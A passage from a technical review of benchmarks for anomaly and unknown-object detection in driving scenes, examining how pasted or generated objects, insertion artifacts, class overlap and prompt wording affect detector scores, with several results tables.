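Dwibedi and colleagues could measure the problem because they tested on real photographs. If they had tested on more pasted images, the same flawed edges would have helped the detector trained on plain pasting, which might then have appeared to work well.

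Test images can carry misleading traces even when nobody has pasted anything into them. Researchers often test image classifiers on photographs from the LSUN and ImageNet collections that have been shrunk to match the small training images. Careless shrinking leaves jagged edges and speckle, so a detector may separate these photographs from the training images by texture alone. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) released "fixed" versions of both resized sets and presented them as a test with harder unknown images.

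The *CSI* method relies on the fact that processing can make a familiar image look unfamiliar to a network. A rotated photograph of a car still shows a car, but a network may treat it as unlike anything in its training set. Tack and colleagues measured this effect for different kinds of alteration by computing the AUROC for telling altered copies of familiar images from the originals. The same measurement would work for insertion.

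### When the training outliers and the test objects are both pasted

In outlier training with pasted objects, every pasted pixel is labelled unknown, and every known object is an original part of the photograph. The training labels are therefore consistent with both "unknown" and "pasted", and the network can reduce its training error by learning to detect either. The hard edge left by pasting is probably easier to learn than the difference between a sofa and the 19 known classes.

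A test set of pasted objects cannot show whether the network has learned to detect unknown objects or the marks of insertion, because its training data contained objects inserted in a similar way. Even if the test objects belong to categories that never occurred in training, the network could detect them by those marks.

However, artifacts cannot fully explain the success of outlier training. In the tests by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier training more than doubled the entropy method's AP on one set of real road obstacles, where there was no insertion to detect. The network must have learned something that carries over to physical objects. It remains uncertain how much further the score rises when the test objects are pasted in.

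Developers can also train a detector on outliers without pasting objects into images. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, used Cityscapes pixels labelled "void", which covers things outside the standard classes. These things were in the street when the camera passed, so they have no insertion artifacts. One of the resulting detectors treats void as an additional class and uses the probability of that class as the anomaly score. It was among the better methods on the pasted test sets, but its mean overlap with the true regions of the known classes was 70.4%, compared with 80.3% for the original network. Void pixels also offer less variety than COCO, since they show only what was in the streets Cityscapes recorded.

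### WayPOP with better and worse insertion

Mohan and colleagues measured how much the quality of insertion affects scores on WayPOP, their benchmark of 3D models rendered into recorded drives. They made four versions of the images. The crudest has no lighting adaptation, occlusion or colour harmonisation, and the other three add these one at a time.

To check whether the steps brought the images closer to the original Waymo footage, the team used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and Kernel Inception Distance (KID). Both start by passing every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and recording its internal features as a list of numbers. FID then describes each set of images by the mean μ of these features and their covariance Σ, which captures how much the features vary and which ones vary together:

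FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature averages 2.0 in the original images and 2.5 in the edited ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Two identical sets have an FID of 0.

KID compares the features without reducing them to a mean and a covariance. For two images with feature lists x and y of length d, it uses the similarity

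k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

and computes the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is zero apart from random variation. The table gives KID multiplied by 1,000, with its standard deviation.

Mohan and colleagues ran two detectors, RbA and Mask2Anomaly, on all four versions. Mask2Anomaly has a region-based architecture similar to RbA's, and its anomaly score is one minus the strongest response of any known class. The PQ values come from a development version of the benchmark, so they differ a little from the team's main results.

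| Version of the images | FID | KID × 1,000 | RbA: unknown PQ | RbA: known PQ | Mask2Anomaly: unknown PQ | Mask2Anomaly: known PQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lighting adaptation or occlusion | 14.8 | 0.544 ± 0.115 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 38.4 | 47.4 |
| Lighting adaptation | 11.8 | 0.206 ± 0.056 | 33.3 | 44.1 | 29.4 | 47.1 |
| Lighting and occlusion | 11.7 | 0.181 ± 0.061 | 32.4 | 44.0 | 27.8 | 47.0 |
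| Full, with harmonisation | 9.7 | 0.057 ± 0.056 | 29.9 | 43.7 | 24.3 | 46.8 |

As the images became more like the originals, unknown PQ fell by 8.1 points for RbA (21% of its initial value) and by 14.1 points for Mask2Anomaly (37%). Lighting adaptation caused more than half of the loss for both detectors. They outlined the objects they still found nearly as well as before. The mean overlap of matched objects fell from 83.4% to 79.1% for RbA and from 81.4% to 78.7% for Mask2Anomaly. The F1 part of PQ fell much further, from 45.6 to 37.8 for RbA and from 47.2 to 30.9 for Mask2Anomaly.

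The ranking of the detectors also changed. Mask2Anomaly was 0.4 points ahead on the crudest images, practically a tie, and RbA was 5.6 points ahead on the full version. A team with only the crude version would have concluded that the two were equally good at finding unknown objects, and would probably have chosen Mask2Anomaly for its higher known PQ.

Mohan and colleagues consider these results consistent with a reduction in artifacts that detectors could use as shortcuts, but add that the results do not show that the final images are free of artifacts or identify the cues that detectors use. FID and KID describe whole images, and an inserted object occupies only a small part of each. The final KID is about one standard deviation from zero, so by this measure the edited images are hardly distinguishable from the originals, but every inserted object could still have a visible seam. The two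 measures also have no obvious target value, because even a perfectly inserted alligator changes the image.

### What the detectors had trained on

Both detectors were trained with inserted COCO objects as outliers. Mask2Anomaly trained its whole network with these objects for 60,000 steps. RbA trained for 60,000 steps without them, then adjusted only its final prediction layers for 5,000 steps with them. The probability of inserting outliers was 0.2 in both cases, so Mask2Anomaly had about twelve times as many training steps in which to learn what an inserted object looks like. Its performance also fell more than RbA's when the insertion improved.

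One would expect that pattern if the detectors had learned to recognise insertion, but two detectors are too few to establish this, and they also compute and process their scores differently. The training objects, from COCO, are cut out of other photographs, whereas WayPOP's test objects are rendered 3D models. Wrong lighting could reveal both kinds as inserted, but the edges and noise of a COCO cut-out may not resemble those of a rendered model.

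The ablation would be more informative about outlier training if it included a detector that had never trained on pasted objects. WayPOP's main results include one, U3HS, which has an unknown PQ of 9.3, while the three detectors trained with pasted outliers score between 27.5 and 34.6. However, U3HS also has a much lower known PQ (32.8, against at least 45.1 for the others), so it may just be a weaker model overall.

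ODISE provides evidence in the other direction. It divides an image into regions using features from a text-to-image generator, and matches the regions to written labels such as "road debris" and "fallen object". Mohan and colleagues used the public version without further training, and its unknown PQ was 30.9, close to RbA's 31.9 in the same test. A detector can therefore score high on WayPOP without outlier training on pasted road scenes. ODISE might still respond to artifacts, but nobody has run U3HS or ODISE on the cruder versions in the published ablation.

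### Artifacts or poor visibility?

The steps that remove artifacts also make the objects harder to see. An object rendered in bright, neutral light stands out in a dim street. Matching its light to the street reduces the contrast, which would make it harder for a human driver to spot too. Hiding part of an object behind a parked car leaves fewer pixels to detect. Mask2Anomaly discards unknown regions smaller than 1,024 pixels, and RbA discards those smaller than 200, so a partly hidden object can fall below the limit or break into pieces that do. This might explain why the occlusion step lowered Mask2Anomaly's score by 1.6 points and RbA's by 0.9, although differences this small could have other causes.

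Fixed thresholds may have enlarged the drop. Each detector uses a single threshold to turn its anomaly scores into objects. If better lighting lowers the scores slightly, many objects can fall below the threshold at once, even if they still score higher than almost everything else in the image. In a separate test on the validation images, RbA's unknown PQ ranged from 18.7 to 22.7 over nine combinations of threshold and minimum size, so these settings alone can move the result by about half of RbA's loss in the ablation. AP covers all thresholds and would have helped to show how much of the drop came from the threshold, but Mohan and colleagues report only PQ and its components.

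Harmonisation and lighting adaptation change the inserted objects but not the real cars and pedestrians. Known PQ should therefore stay about the same whether the detectors lost an artifact they had been using or had more trouble seeing the object, so its stability is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

Unrealistic contrast is as harmful as a hard edge when predicting performance on real objects, since both help a detector only in the synthetic test. If the adapted lighting is closer to real lighting, the crudest images overstated performance under either explanation. But a lower score is not necessarily more accurate. A real orange crate stands out against grey asphalt, and if harmonisation mutes a rendered crate too much, the synthetic test becomes harder than the real one and understates the detectors' performance.

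Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully reproduce the shadows, indirect light, material appearance or camera response of a particular scene. An object without a proper shadow may be easier to detect because it looks pasted, or harder to detect because a real object's shadow helps to separate it from the road. So although the ablation shows that scores depend heavily on the insertion method, it does not show that 29.9 is closer than 32.4 to RbA's performance on real objects.

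Inserting a familiar object, such as a rendered 3D model of a car, in the same four ways would distinguish the explanations. If the detectors respond to artifacts, they should flag many of the crudely inserted cars as unknown, and fewer as the insertion improves. If the later steps only reduce visibility, the detectors should recognise the crudely inserted cars as cars and overlook more of them in the later versions. The AUROC for telling inserted cars from original ones, as in the measurement by Tack and colleagues, would show how well a detector can use the artifacts, with 50% meaning that it cannot use them. Mohan and colleagues report no test of this kind.

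### How the Fishyscapes team checked its blending

Blum and colleagues did add familiar objects to Fishyscapes Web, their changing collection of pasted web images, after an early edition had produced suspicious results. In the March 2019 edition, embedding density had the highest AP of all methods. For the June edition, the team collected new objects and improved the blending, which included a new colour adjustment. The table compares the results that Blum and colleagues published in 2019. (Nearest neighbours compares a pixel's features with the most similar features from the training images. Random dropout runs the network several times with some of its units switched off and measures how much the outputs disagree.)

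| Method | AP, March | AP, June | FPR95, March | FPR95, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.6 | 2.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 23.6 | 23.8 | 33.4 | 37.8 |
| Random dropout | 52.1 | 54.7 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Void as an extra class | 52.9 | 56.8 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.4 | 36.5 | 13.7 | 33.1 |
| Embedding density, best variant | 78.9 | 41.9 | 9.3 | 47.1 |

Embedding density lost almost half of its AP, and its false alarm rate rose fivefold. Nearest neighbours, which also relies on internal features, got worse too. The other methods held steady or improved, so it is unlikely that the June objects were simply harder to see. The WayPOP ablation had no such unaffected method for comparison, because both of its detectors declined. But the objects and the blending changed together, so the new objects may have had some property that made them harder to detect only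 for the methods based on features. Whatever the cause, a team choosing a detector would have picked embedding density in March and the one trained on void pixels in June.

In 2019 Blum and colleagues took the drop as a sign that these methods are sensitive to visual appearance. In the journal version of *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2021) concluded more specifically that the embedding-based methods "were picking up blending artifacts" in March 2019 and that the June blending appeared to have fixed the problem.

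Blum and colleagues' evidence for the repair came from a check they introduced in January 2020. They cut unobstructed cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bikes out of the Cityscapes training images. For each test image, a program then randomly chose whether to blend in an unknown object or one of these familiar ones. A detector that flags everything pasted now raises false alarms on the familiar objects. If the two kinds are equally common and similar in size, only about half of the pixels it flags are unknown, so its AP cannot rise much above 50. Blum and colleagues report that adding the familiar objects did not affect the embedding methods.

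The check was easier to pass because the familiar objects did not go through quite the same process as the unknown ones. The program skipped the colour adjustment and random placement for them. They also came from Cityscapes itself, so their sharpness, noise and lighting already resembled those of the scenes around them, and they came from the same images on which the segmentation network had trained. An object from the web carries traces of another camera and of whatever software its owner used. A detector could flag web objects because of these traces, rather than because the objects are unfamiliar, and still leave the pasted Cityscapes cars alone.

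The overall AP is also an imprecise measure of the result, because replacing some of the unknown objects with familiar ones reduces the share of unknown pixels, which by itself tends to lower every method's AP. Comparing the false alarm rate on the pasted cars with the rate on cars already in the photographs would have been more direct. Blum and colleagues also do not report running the check with the old March blending, so they did not show that it would have detected the fault that prompted their suspicion.

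## Are the objects that benchmarks label unknown really new to the model?

A dog is a poor test of novelty if the detector learned about dogs in training, whether the dog was really in the photograph or was perfectly inserted into it. This problem affects both synthetic and real benchmarks. It is especially likely in open-set extensions, which are existing driving datasets to which researchers add unknown objects or labels for them, because detectors often train on the same dataset or a similar one.

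Familiarity with an object can raise or lower a detector's score, depending on what the detector learned about it. If the detector learned the object as a known class, it will rightly leave the object unflagged, and the benchmark will count this as a miss. If it learned to treat the object as background, it may ignore the object. If it learned the object as an example of the unknown, it will have an advantage that it lacks with other objects.

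### An audit of ImageNet test sets

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in image classification. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined the sets of unknown images usually used to test classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched 400 random images from each set for objects from those classes and found them in 59.5% of the images in a set of places, 57.0% in a set of wild species and 2.5% in a set of plants. Some "unknown" categories were known classes under another name, such as "hayfield", since ImageNet has a class for hay. Other images contained a known object by chance, such as a plate next to a table knife.

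The contamination made detectors look worse than they were. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on the species set were images that contained a known class. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from that set, the share of unknown images that passed as familiar fell by 25.6 points for maximum softmax and by 33.2 points for a method based on the network's internal features. The contamination had therefore also hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

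Better models can suffer more. In one image of an almost empty desert road, a modern network recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and lost credit for it. An older network failed to recognise anything and got the credit. To see how this can reverse a ranking, suppose that a share c of the supposedly unknown objects belongs to known classes. A detector that flags a share r of the truly new objects and a share f of the familiar ones has a measured recall of

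(1 − c)r + cf

With c = 0.2, a detector with r = 0.90 and f = 0.05 scores 0.73, while a worse detector with r = 0.85 and f = 0.40 scores 0.76.

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that filtering by class name is not enough and that people must check every image. Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 hand-checked images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger dataset, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, also checked by people.

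Driving benchmarks do not seem to have had a comparable audit. Known objects that appear by chance matter less there, because the labels usually apply to pixels or boxes, so a car beside an unknown crate still counts as a car. But wrongly chosen categories matter just as much. The best-documented case is Lost and Found, whose "unknown" objects include children and bicycles. Shoeb and colleagues used a filtered version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, with 1,043 test images. Chan and colleagues counted 1,203 in the original, so the filtering seems to have removed about 13%.

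### Held-out classes that stay in the training images

Hendrycks and colleagues removed every training image that showed a held-out class. Deleting only the labels is easier, but the detector then still trains on pictures of the objects that later count as unknown.

The effect depends on how training treats unlabelled regions. A standard object detector is trained to treat everything without a label as background, so it learns to ignore the held-out class. A segmentation network often skips unlabelled pixels and gets no direct training signal from them. Some methods use unlabelled regions as examples of the unknown, which would raise their scores if the held-out objects are among them. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) object to this practice and train their own LiDAR detector without such regions.

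In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) measured how much detection suffers when objects are treated as background in training. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street photographs and trained detectors to find them as one additional class. In one experiment they removed the labels from painted objects of 20 categories but left the objects in the images. On the RoadAnomaly web photographs, the average precision (AP) of one detector fell from 26.0 to 20.0, and that of another from 29.3 to 20.1. When they removed the objects as well as the labels, the detectors' AP was 25.8 and 28.4 respectively. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from leaving visible objects unlabelled.

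The effect in this experiment may be larger than it would be with real held-out classes. The unlabelled objects came from the same generator as the labelled ones, so the detectors received contradictory training signals about generated objects in general. But the effect probably has the same direction with real classes, so a benchmark with visible held-out classes can understate how well an object detector would find something it has never encountered.

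Ilyas and colleagues' main set-up probably contains a natural case of the same conflict. They left traffic cones and barriers off the list of known classes, partly because RoadAnomaly treats them as unknown. Real cones presumably remained in the street photographs without labels, while "pylon" was one of the objects for the generator to add. Real cones would then have counted as background and generated ones as unknown.

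### Rare objects from datasets that models train on

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 5,937 unusual objects that could block the car, found in 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE. For KITTI and nuScenes, Li and colleagues started from uncommon objects that those datasets had already labelled. They treated a class as common if it was on the class list of a fourth dataset, SODA10M, so an object can be novel in CODA and still be on the class list of the model under test. Most of the objects in CODA are traffic facilities such as cones and barriers, which are ordinary classes in nuScenes. Li and colleagues also deliberately included unusual members of common classes, such as an odd-looking cyclist, but these make up fewer than 10% of the objects.

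One limitation of CODA, according to Mosco and colleagues, is that some of its anomalies may appear in the training data. If those objects were labelled in training, the benchmark penalises the model for recognising them correctly, as in the ImageNet sets. If they were unlabelled, the model may have learned to ignore them. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by using detectors trained on SODA10M, BDD100K and Waymo data. It arises when another team trains on one of the three datasets that CODA draws on, as LiDAR researchers often do. Leaving CODA's 1,500 scenes out of training would help, but neighbouring frames from the same drives may show the same objects.

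Searching with software also makes the selection of objects depend on what existing models recognise. In the ONCE recordings, Li and colleagues discarded candidates that a detector of common objects recognised, so CODA is biased towards objects that this detector missed. They also discarded candidates that a Cityscapes model labelled as road, fence or other background. This step could have removed a sofa that the model mistook for road, although a benchmark should include such objects.

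### Overlap with the training outliers

The categories used in outlier training may also appear in the test. COCO, for instance, contains all 12 object categories of Fishyscapes Static, including sheep and sofas. Unless developers leave these categories out of training, a detector can do well on Static by finding the kinds of object it learned to flag, even if the pasting leaves no trace. Shoeb and colleagues question whether objects used in outlier training are still out-of-distribution, and note that there is little research on how the choice of outliers affects results.

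Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene and got 90 categories. Twenty of these also occur in the real test sets: nine kinds of road debris, such as cardboard and tyres, and eleven animals. They retrained their detectors without these 20 and, for comparison, without 20 others that occur in none of the tests, such as printers and lamps.

For DINO-DETR, which uses only images, removing the shared categories lowered AP by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and removing the others lowered it by 0.1 to 0.5. The overlap itself therefore added about one point at most. For Grounding DINO, which also takes text, removing the shared categories lowered AP by 0.9 points on RoadAnomaly and 3.6 on Lost and Found, while removing the others lowered it by 1.6 and 4.1. Grounding DINO apparently benefited from the variety of outlier categories, with no measurable extra gain from the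 shared ones.

This is fairly good evidence that outlier training teaches something broader than a list of categories. But the list of 90 includes close relatives, such as sheep, goat and antelope, so removing one of them leaves similar shapes in the training set. Both detectors had also learned from other data before outlier training. DINO-DETR started from a version trained on COCO, which includes labelled sheep and dogs, so removing these animals from the outliers did not make them new to the detector.

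### Models that have seen nearly everything

Pretraining exposes even ordinary driving detectors to many of the kinds of objects used in tests. U3HS, Mask2Anomaly and RbA, which were tested on WayPOP, all start from a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's classes include the American alligator and the acoustic guitar, and WayPOP's pool of inserted objects also has alligators and guitars. The detectors' driving labels do not cover these objects, but the network may still have features that distinguish them from a road.

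Open-vocabulary models such as ODISE, which match image regions to written labels (prompts), have even broader exposure because they learn from large collections of images and text. Hardly any object with a common name is new to them. However, Mohan and colleagues found that this exposure does not guarantee detection. Of the five such models they tested on WayPOP, all except ODISE had an unknown PQ of 1.0 or less.

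Mohan and colleagues attribute several of these failures to the model filtering out regions before comparing them with the prompts. A classifier trained on a fixed list of classes assigns each proposed region to a listed class or to "void", and the model discards regions that are probably void. It may therefore discard a region containing a guitar before it can match the region to "debris". The successful version of ODISE learned from image captions, which are not tied to a fixed list, so it keeps more such regions. A low score can thus come from the filtering step even if the object was familiar to the model.

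ODISE's result depends heavily on the wording of the prompts for unknown objects, although its known PQ stays between 24.0 and 24.4. The full vocabulary in the last row has ten phrases, including "lost cargo", "debris" and "stray object".

| Prompts for unknown objects | Unknown PQ |
|---|---|
| unknown object | 7.7 |
| foreign object | 12.4 |
| unknown object, unseen object, novel object, foreign object | 17.4 |
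| object, thing, item, entity | 17.7 |
| road hazard, road debris, fallen object, obstacle | 23.3 |
| Full vocabulary | 30.9 |

ODISE would rank below U3HS (9.3), the weakest of the four detectors built for unknown objects, with its worst prompt, but it ranks above Mask2Anomaly (27.5) and just below RbA (31.9) with its best. Few captions describe anything as an "unknown object", which may be why that prompt works so badly. Phrases such as "lost cargo" describe what people might expect to find on a road, so a good score partly reflects how well the developers guessed what the test contained.

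Training does not entirely remove the dependence on words. Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO to find unknown objects under one fixed class name. Changing the name from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 21.4 to 26.9 but lowered it on Lost and Found from 27.4 to 25.7.

WayPOP's two object collections show a related effect. ODISE's unknown PQ was 30.9 on objects from Objaverse v1.0, which have recognisable category names, and 23.6 on the more diverse objects from Objaverse-XL. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the names helped the model match objects to meanings. But none of the prompts for unknown objects named a guitar or an alligator, so any such help was indirect. The category names come from LVIS, a set of labels for the COCO photographs. ODISE was trained on COCO, so its training data probably included many of these kinds of object.

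Familiarity may not explain the whole drop of 7.3 points. RbA, Mask2Anomaly and PoDS, the best detector in the test, also lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points on the second collection, although U3HS gained 3.9. The two collections differ in object size and come partly from different drives. Mohan and colleagues chose the prompts using validation clips that contain only objects from the first collection.

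### New to the label list, or new to all training data?

Researchers disagree about what "unknown" should mean for such models. Mohan and colleagues call an object unknown if it falls outside the list of known classes, while Shoeb and colleagues call it unknown if its category was absent from training. Read strictly, the second definition would disqualify much of WayPOP as a test of ODISE, and the alligators as a test of RbA.

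There are practical reasons to define unknown objects by the label list. The car has to respond to an object outside the list whether or not the model saw pictures of it earlier in training. A manufacturer that uses a broadly pretrained model in its cars also gets the benefit of that earlier exposure on the road. And anyone can check an object against WayPOP's 22 known classes, which can't be done reliably with the enormous image collections used to train an open-vocabulary model.

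These tests were originally created because no training set covers everything on the road, and the stricter definition fits that reason. Objects chosen from lists of named categories are probably things that people often photograph and describe. A model might detect guitars because it trained on thousands of them but miss a torn sheet of insulation, and the benchmark's average score would not show the difference.

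Defining unknown objects as those missing from the label list seems better for predicting performance on the road, provided that the test objects are about as familiar to the model as those it will meet in traffic. Measuring the realism gap likewise requires synthetic and real objects that are about equally familiar. If the synthetic unknowns are guitars and alligators and the real ones are unidentifiable scrap, a pretrained model may do better on the synthetic set because it has seen similar objects before, regardless of how they are rendered. But a claim that a detector can find objects unlike anything in its training requires the stricter definition, which excludes objects that appeared anywhere in the training data. For the largest models, that claim may be impossible to verify.

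### Dragons, asteroids and wooden crates

A team that selects objects for their novelty can end up with ones rarely found on roads. WayPOP's pool includes dragons and asteroids, for example, although it also has more plausible objects such as cupboards and wooden crates. Screening out everything that resembles a known class prevents the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, but it also removes borderline cases that a car may meet, such as an odd home-made trailer.

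A detector's average recall can be misleading if striking objects are more common in the test pool than on the road. Suppose a detector finds 95% of bulky, striking objects and 60% of flat debris. Its recall would be 88% on a test pool where 80% of the objects are striking and the rest are flat debris, but only 63.5% on a road where 90% of the unknown objects are flat debris.

Mohan and colleagues defend their pool of objects as diverse, which they say makes the evaluation more thorough and better matches the variability of the real world. This argument has some merit, because a detector only has to register a dragon as an object in the way, not identify it, and an asteroid a metre across looks much like a boulder. They also warn that the objects' names are approximate and may not match their shapes.

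Ilyas and colleagues' training results support the idea that odd objects can teach general skills. Adding generated outliers from their 90 categories, which include manatees, walruses and platypuses, raised DINO-DETR's AP from 12.0 to 48.7 on real photographs of road obstacles. However, objects that are useful for training may still be poor tests of real performance.

WayPOP's two collections can be used to partly test whether the choice of objects changes the ranking of detectors. PoDS, RbA, Mask2Anomaly and U3HS rank in that order on both the collection with stranger objects and the more ordinary one. ODISE, however, is ahead of Mask2Anomaly on WayPOP's first collection and behind it on the second. The choice of objects seems to matter most when a comparison includes a model, like ODISE, with much broader pretraining than the others. Both collections consist of rendered objects, and neither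 matches how often different kinds of debris appear on real roads, so these results don't establish whether the same order would hold there.

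## Do camera results on synthetic unknowns predict results on real ones?

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, made the strongest case that camera results on synthetic unknowns predict results on real ones. They tested 40 segmentation networks on both generated and real objects, and the networks that did well on the generated objects mostly did well on the real ones. Other comparisons tested fewer detectors, from one to about a dozen, but those detectors are closer to what a carmaker would use.

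### Forty networks on generated and real objects

Loiseau and colleagues, most of them at the research lab valeo.ai, used Stable Diffusion to add objects to Cityscapes photographs.

1. It picks a square box at random in the lower three quarters of the image. The sides are between a quarter and half of the image's height, or 256 to 512 pixels.
2. It crops an area 1.5 times as wide and high as the box, so that the generator has some of the street as context, and resizes the crop to 512 by 512 pixels.
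3. It fills the box with random noise, and the generator turns the noise into an object named in a prompt, such as "A photo of an armchair".
4. A segmentation model that accepts text, Grounded Segment Anything, outlines the object, which provides the label.
5. The program pastes the result back into the photograph, adds some noise and has the generator remove it again. This softens the visible border of the box.

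The 42 types of object include bathtubs, vases, refrigerators, flamingos and polar bears. The program made 23,040 images without human help. Some contained strange details, so people also selected 656 good ones, rejecting fragments, such as an animal's head, and objects with badly mismatched colours.

All 40 networks were trained only on Cityscapes, and they ranged from small, fast ones such as MobileNetV3 to large transformers. None was built to detect unknown objects, so the team used entropy and the largest logit as anomaly scores. For the test on real objects, they chose RoadAnomaly21, the set of 100 web photographs, because its objects are about as large as the generated ones.

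They compared the two tests with the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the results lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. For entropy on unknown objects, r was 0.94. For the detection scores (FPR95, AUROC and two versions of AP), it was around 0.8 with the 656 selected images and somewhat lower with all 23,040.

The 0.94 is the less informative result because some networks give less extreme probabilities than others on everything. Their entropy is higher on both real and generated sofas, whether or not they can tell a sofa from a car. Detection scores compare unknown pixels with known ones, as a detector must.

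Loiseau and colleagues see generated tests as a first step that removes weak prototypes before anyone pays for real data. Their images also became part of BRAVO, a benchmark for the reliability of segmentation models. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on it. The official ranking does not compare synthetic and real results, although BRAVO could provide a further comparison of them. According to *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the ranking uses the harmonic mean of a score S for labelling known classes and a score O for detecting unknown objects, 2SO/(S + O). An entry can therefore rise in the ranking by labelling roads and cars better in bad weather.

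### Generated cars

To check whether the 40 networks were responding to the inpainting rather than to the objects, Loiseau and colleagues also inpainted cars into the Cityscapes scenes. The networks responded similarly to generated and real cars, but very differently to generated unknown objects.

The WayPOP ablation lacked this kind of control, and the one in Fishyscapes was less clean because the familiar objects skipped part of the insertion process. This control makes it unlikely that traces of inpainting explain the correlation for these 40 networks.

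The result may not hold for detectors trained with outliers, which may have learned to recognise when an object has been inserted. Repeating the control with these detectors would take little work, since the generated cars already exist.

### What a correlation of 0.8 allows

A correlation of 0.8 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variance in the real scores unexplained. For someone choosing between two networks, it is more useful to know how often the synthetic test picks the better one. If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the probability that two randomly chosen networks have the same order in both tests is

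½ + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.8, the synthetic test would pick the wrong network in about one comparison out of five. With 40 independent networks, the 95% confidence interval for r would run from 0.65 to 0.89. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are related, including eight versions of one model, SegFormer.

The wide range of quality among the networks also helps the correlation. A team near the end of development compares detectors that are all fairly good. Suppose their synthetic scores have only a fraction u of the original spread, while the scatter around the line stays the same. The correlation becomes

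r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.5, r′ is 0.55, and the two tests agree on only 69% of pairs. This fits the use Loiseau and colleagues propose. A generated test separates a poor network from a good one much more reliably than it ranks two good ones.

Some of the correlation may have little to do with unknown objects. Large modern networks tend to do better at most things, so even a test without unknown objects might predict how they rank on RoadAnomaly21. In a separate experiment on weather and geography, Loiseau and colleagues compared their generated images with a baseline of this kind, the network's ordinary accuracy on Cityscapes. Accuracy on generated night scenes predicted accuracy on real ones far better than Cityscapes accuracy did (r = 0.85 against 0.39). For Indian streets, Cityscapes accuracy was the slightly better predictor (0.78 against 0.71). They report no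 such baseline for unknown objects, so it is hard to say how much the generated objects contributed to the correlation of 0.8.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are at the same level. If every network scored 15 points higher on generated objects than on real ones, r would still be 1. The AP levels could not match here anyway, because AP depends on the share of pixels that are unknown. The average box covers about 7% of the image and the object fills only part of the box, while about 14% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21 are unknown. RoadAnomaly21 also differs from Cityscapes in its cameras and places, differences that Loiseau and colleagues say confuse weaker networks even in the background.

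### Thirteen detectors on four test sets

Dedicated detectors are a harder test. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) collects results for 13 detectors, including its own, on the public validation sets of the main benchmarks. In the table, "Static" is Fishyscapes Static, which has pasted objects, and "L&F" is Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which has staged ones.

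Among the detectors new to this section, PEBAL trains the network with an option to abstain. DenseHybrid combines a classifier with a model of what normal data look like. RPL leaves the segmentation network unchanged and trains an extra module to detect anomalies. SynBoost rebuilds the image with a generator and looks for differences from the original. SML adjusts the largest logit so it is comparable across classes. Maskomaly reinterprets the masks of a region-based network without more training, and Yan and Elger's method adds a search for gaps in the region the network labels as road.

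| Detector | Outlier training | Static: AP | L&F: AP | RoadAnomaly21: AP | RoadObstacle21: AP | Static: FPR95 | L&F: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 95.2 | 69.4 | 95.5 | 92.8 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| RPL | Yes | 92.5 | 70.6 | 88.6 | 96.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 92.1 | 58.8 | 53.1 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 76.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 89.5 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| RbA with outliers | Yes | 75.5 | 70.8 | 91.1 | 98.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
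| Maximised entropy | Yes | 72.9 | 41.3 | 80.1 | 94.1 | 13.6 | 37.7 |
| SynBoost | No | 66.4 | 60.6 | 68.8 | 81.4 | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| Yan and Elger's method | No | 65.4 | 67.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 31.6 | 11.2 |
| RbA | No | 59.1 | 61.0 | 86.9 | 95.9 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| Maskomaly | No | 53.1 | 17.2 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 40.9 | 35.7 |
| SML | No | 48.7 | 36.6 | 21.7 | 18.6 | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| MaxLogit | No | 28.0 | 18.8 | – | – | 28.5 | 38.1 |
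| Maximum softmax | No | 14.2 | 6.0 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 34.1 | 45.6 |

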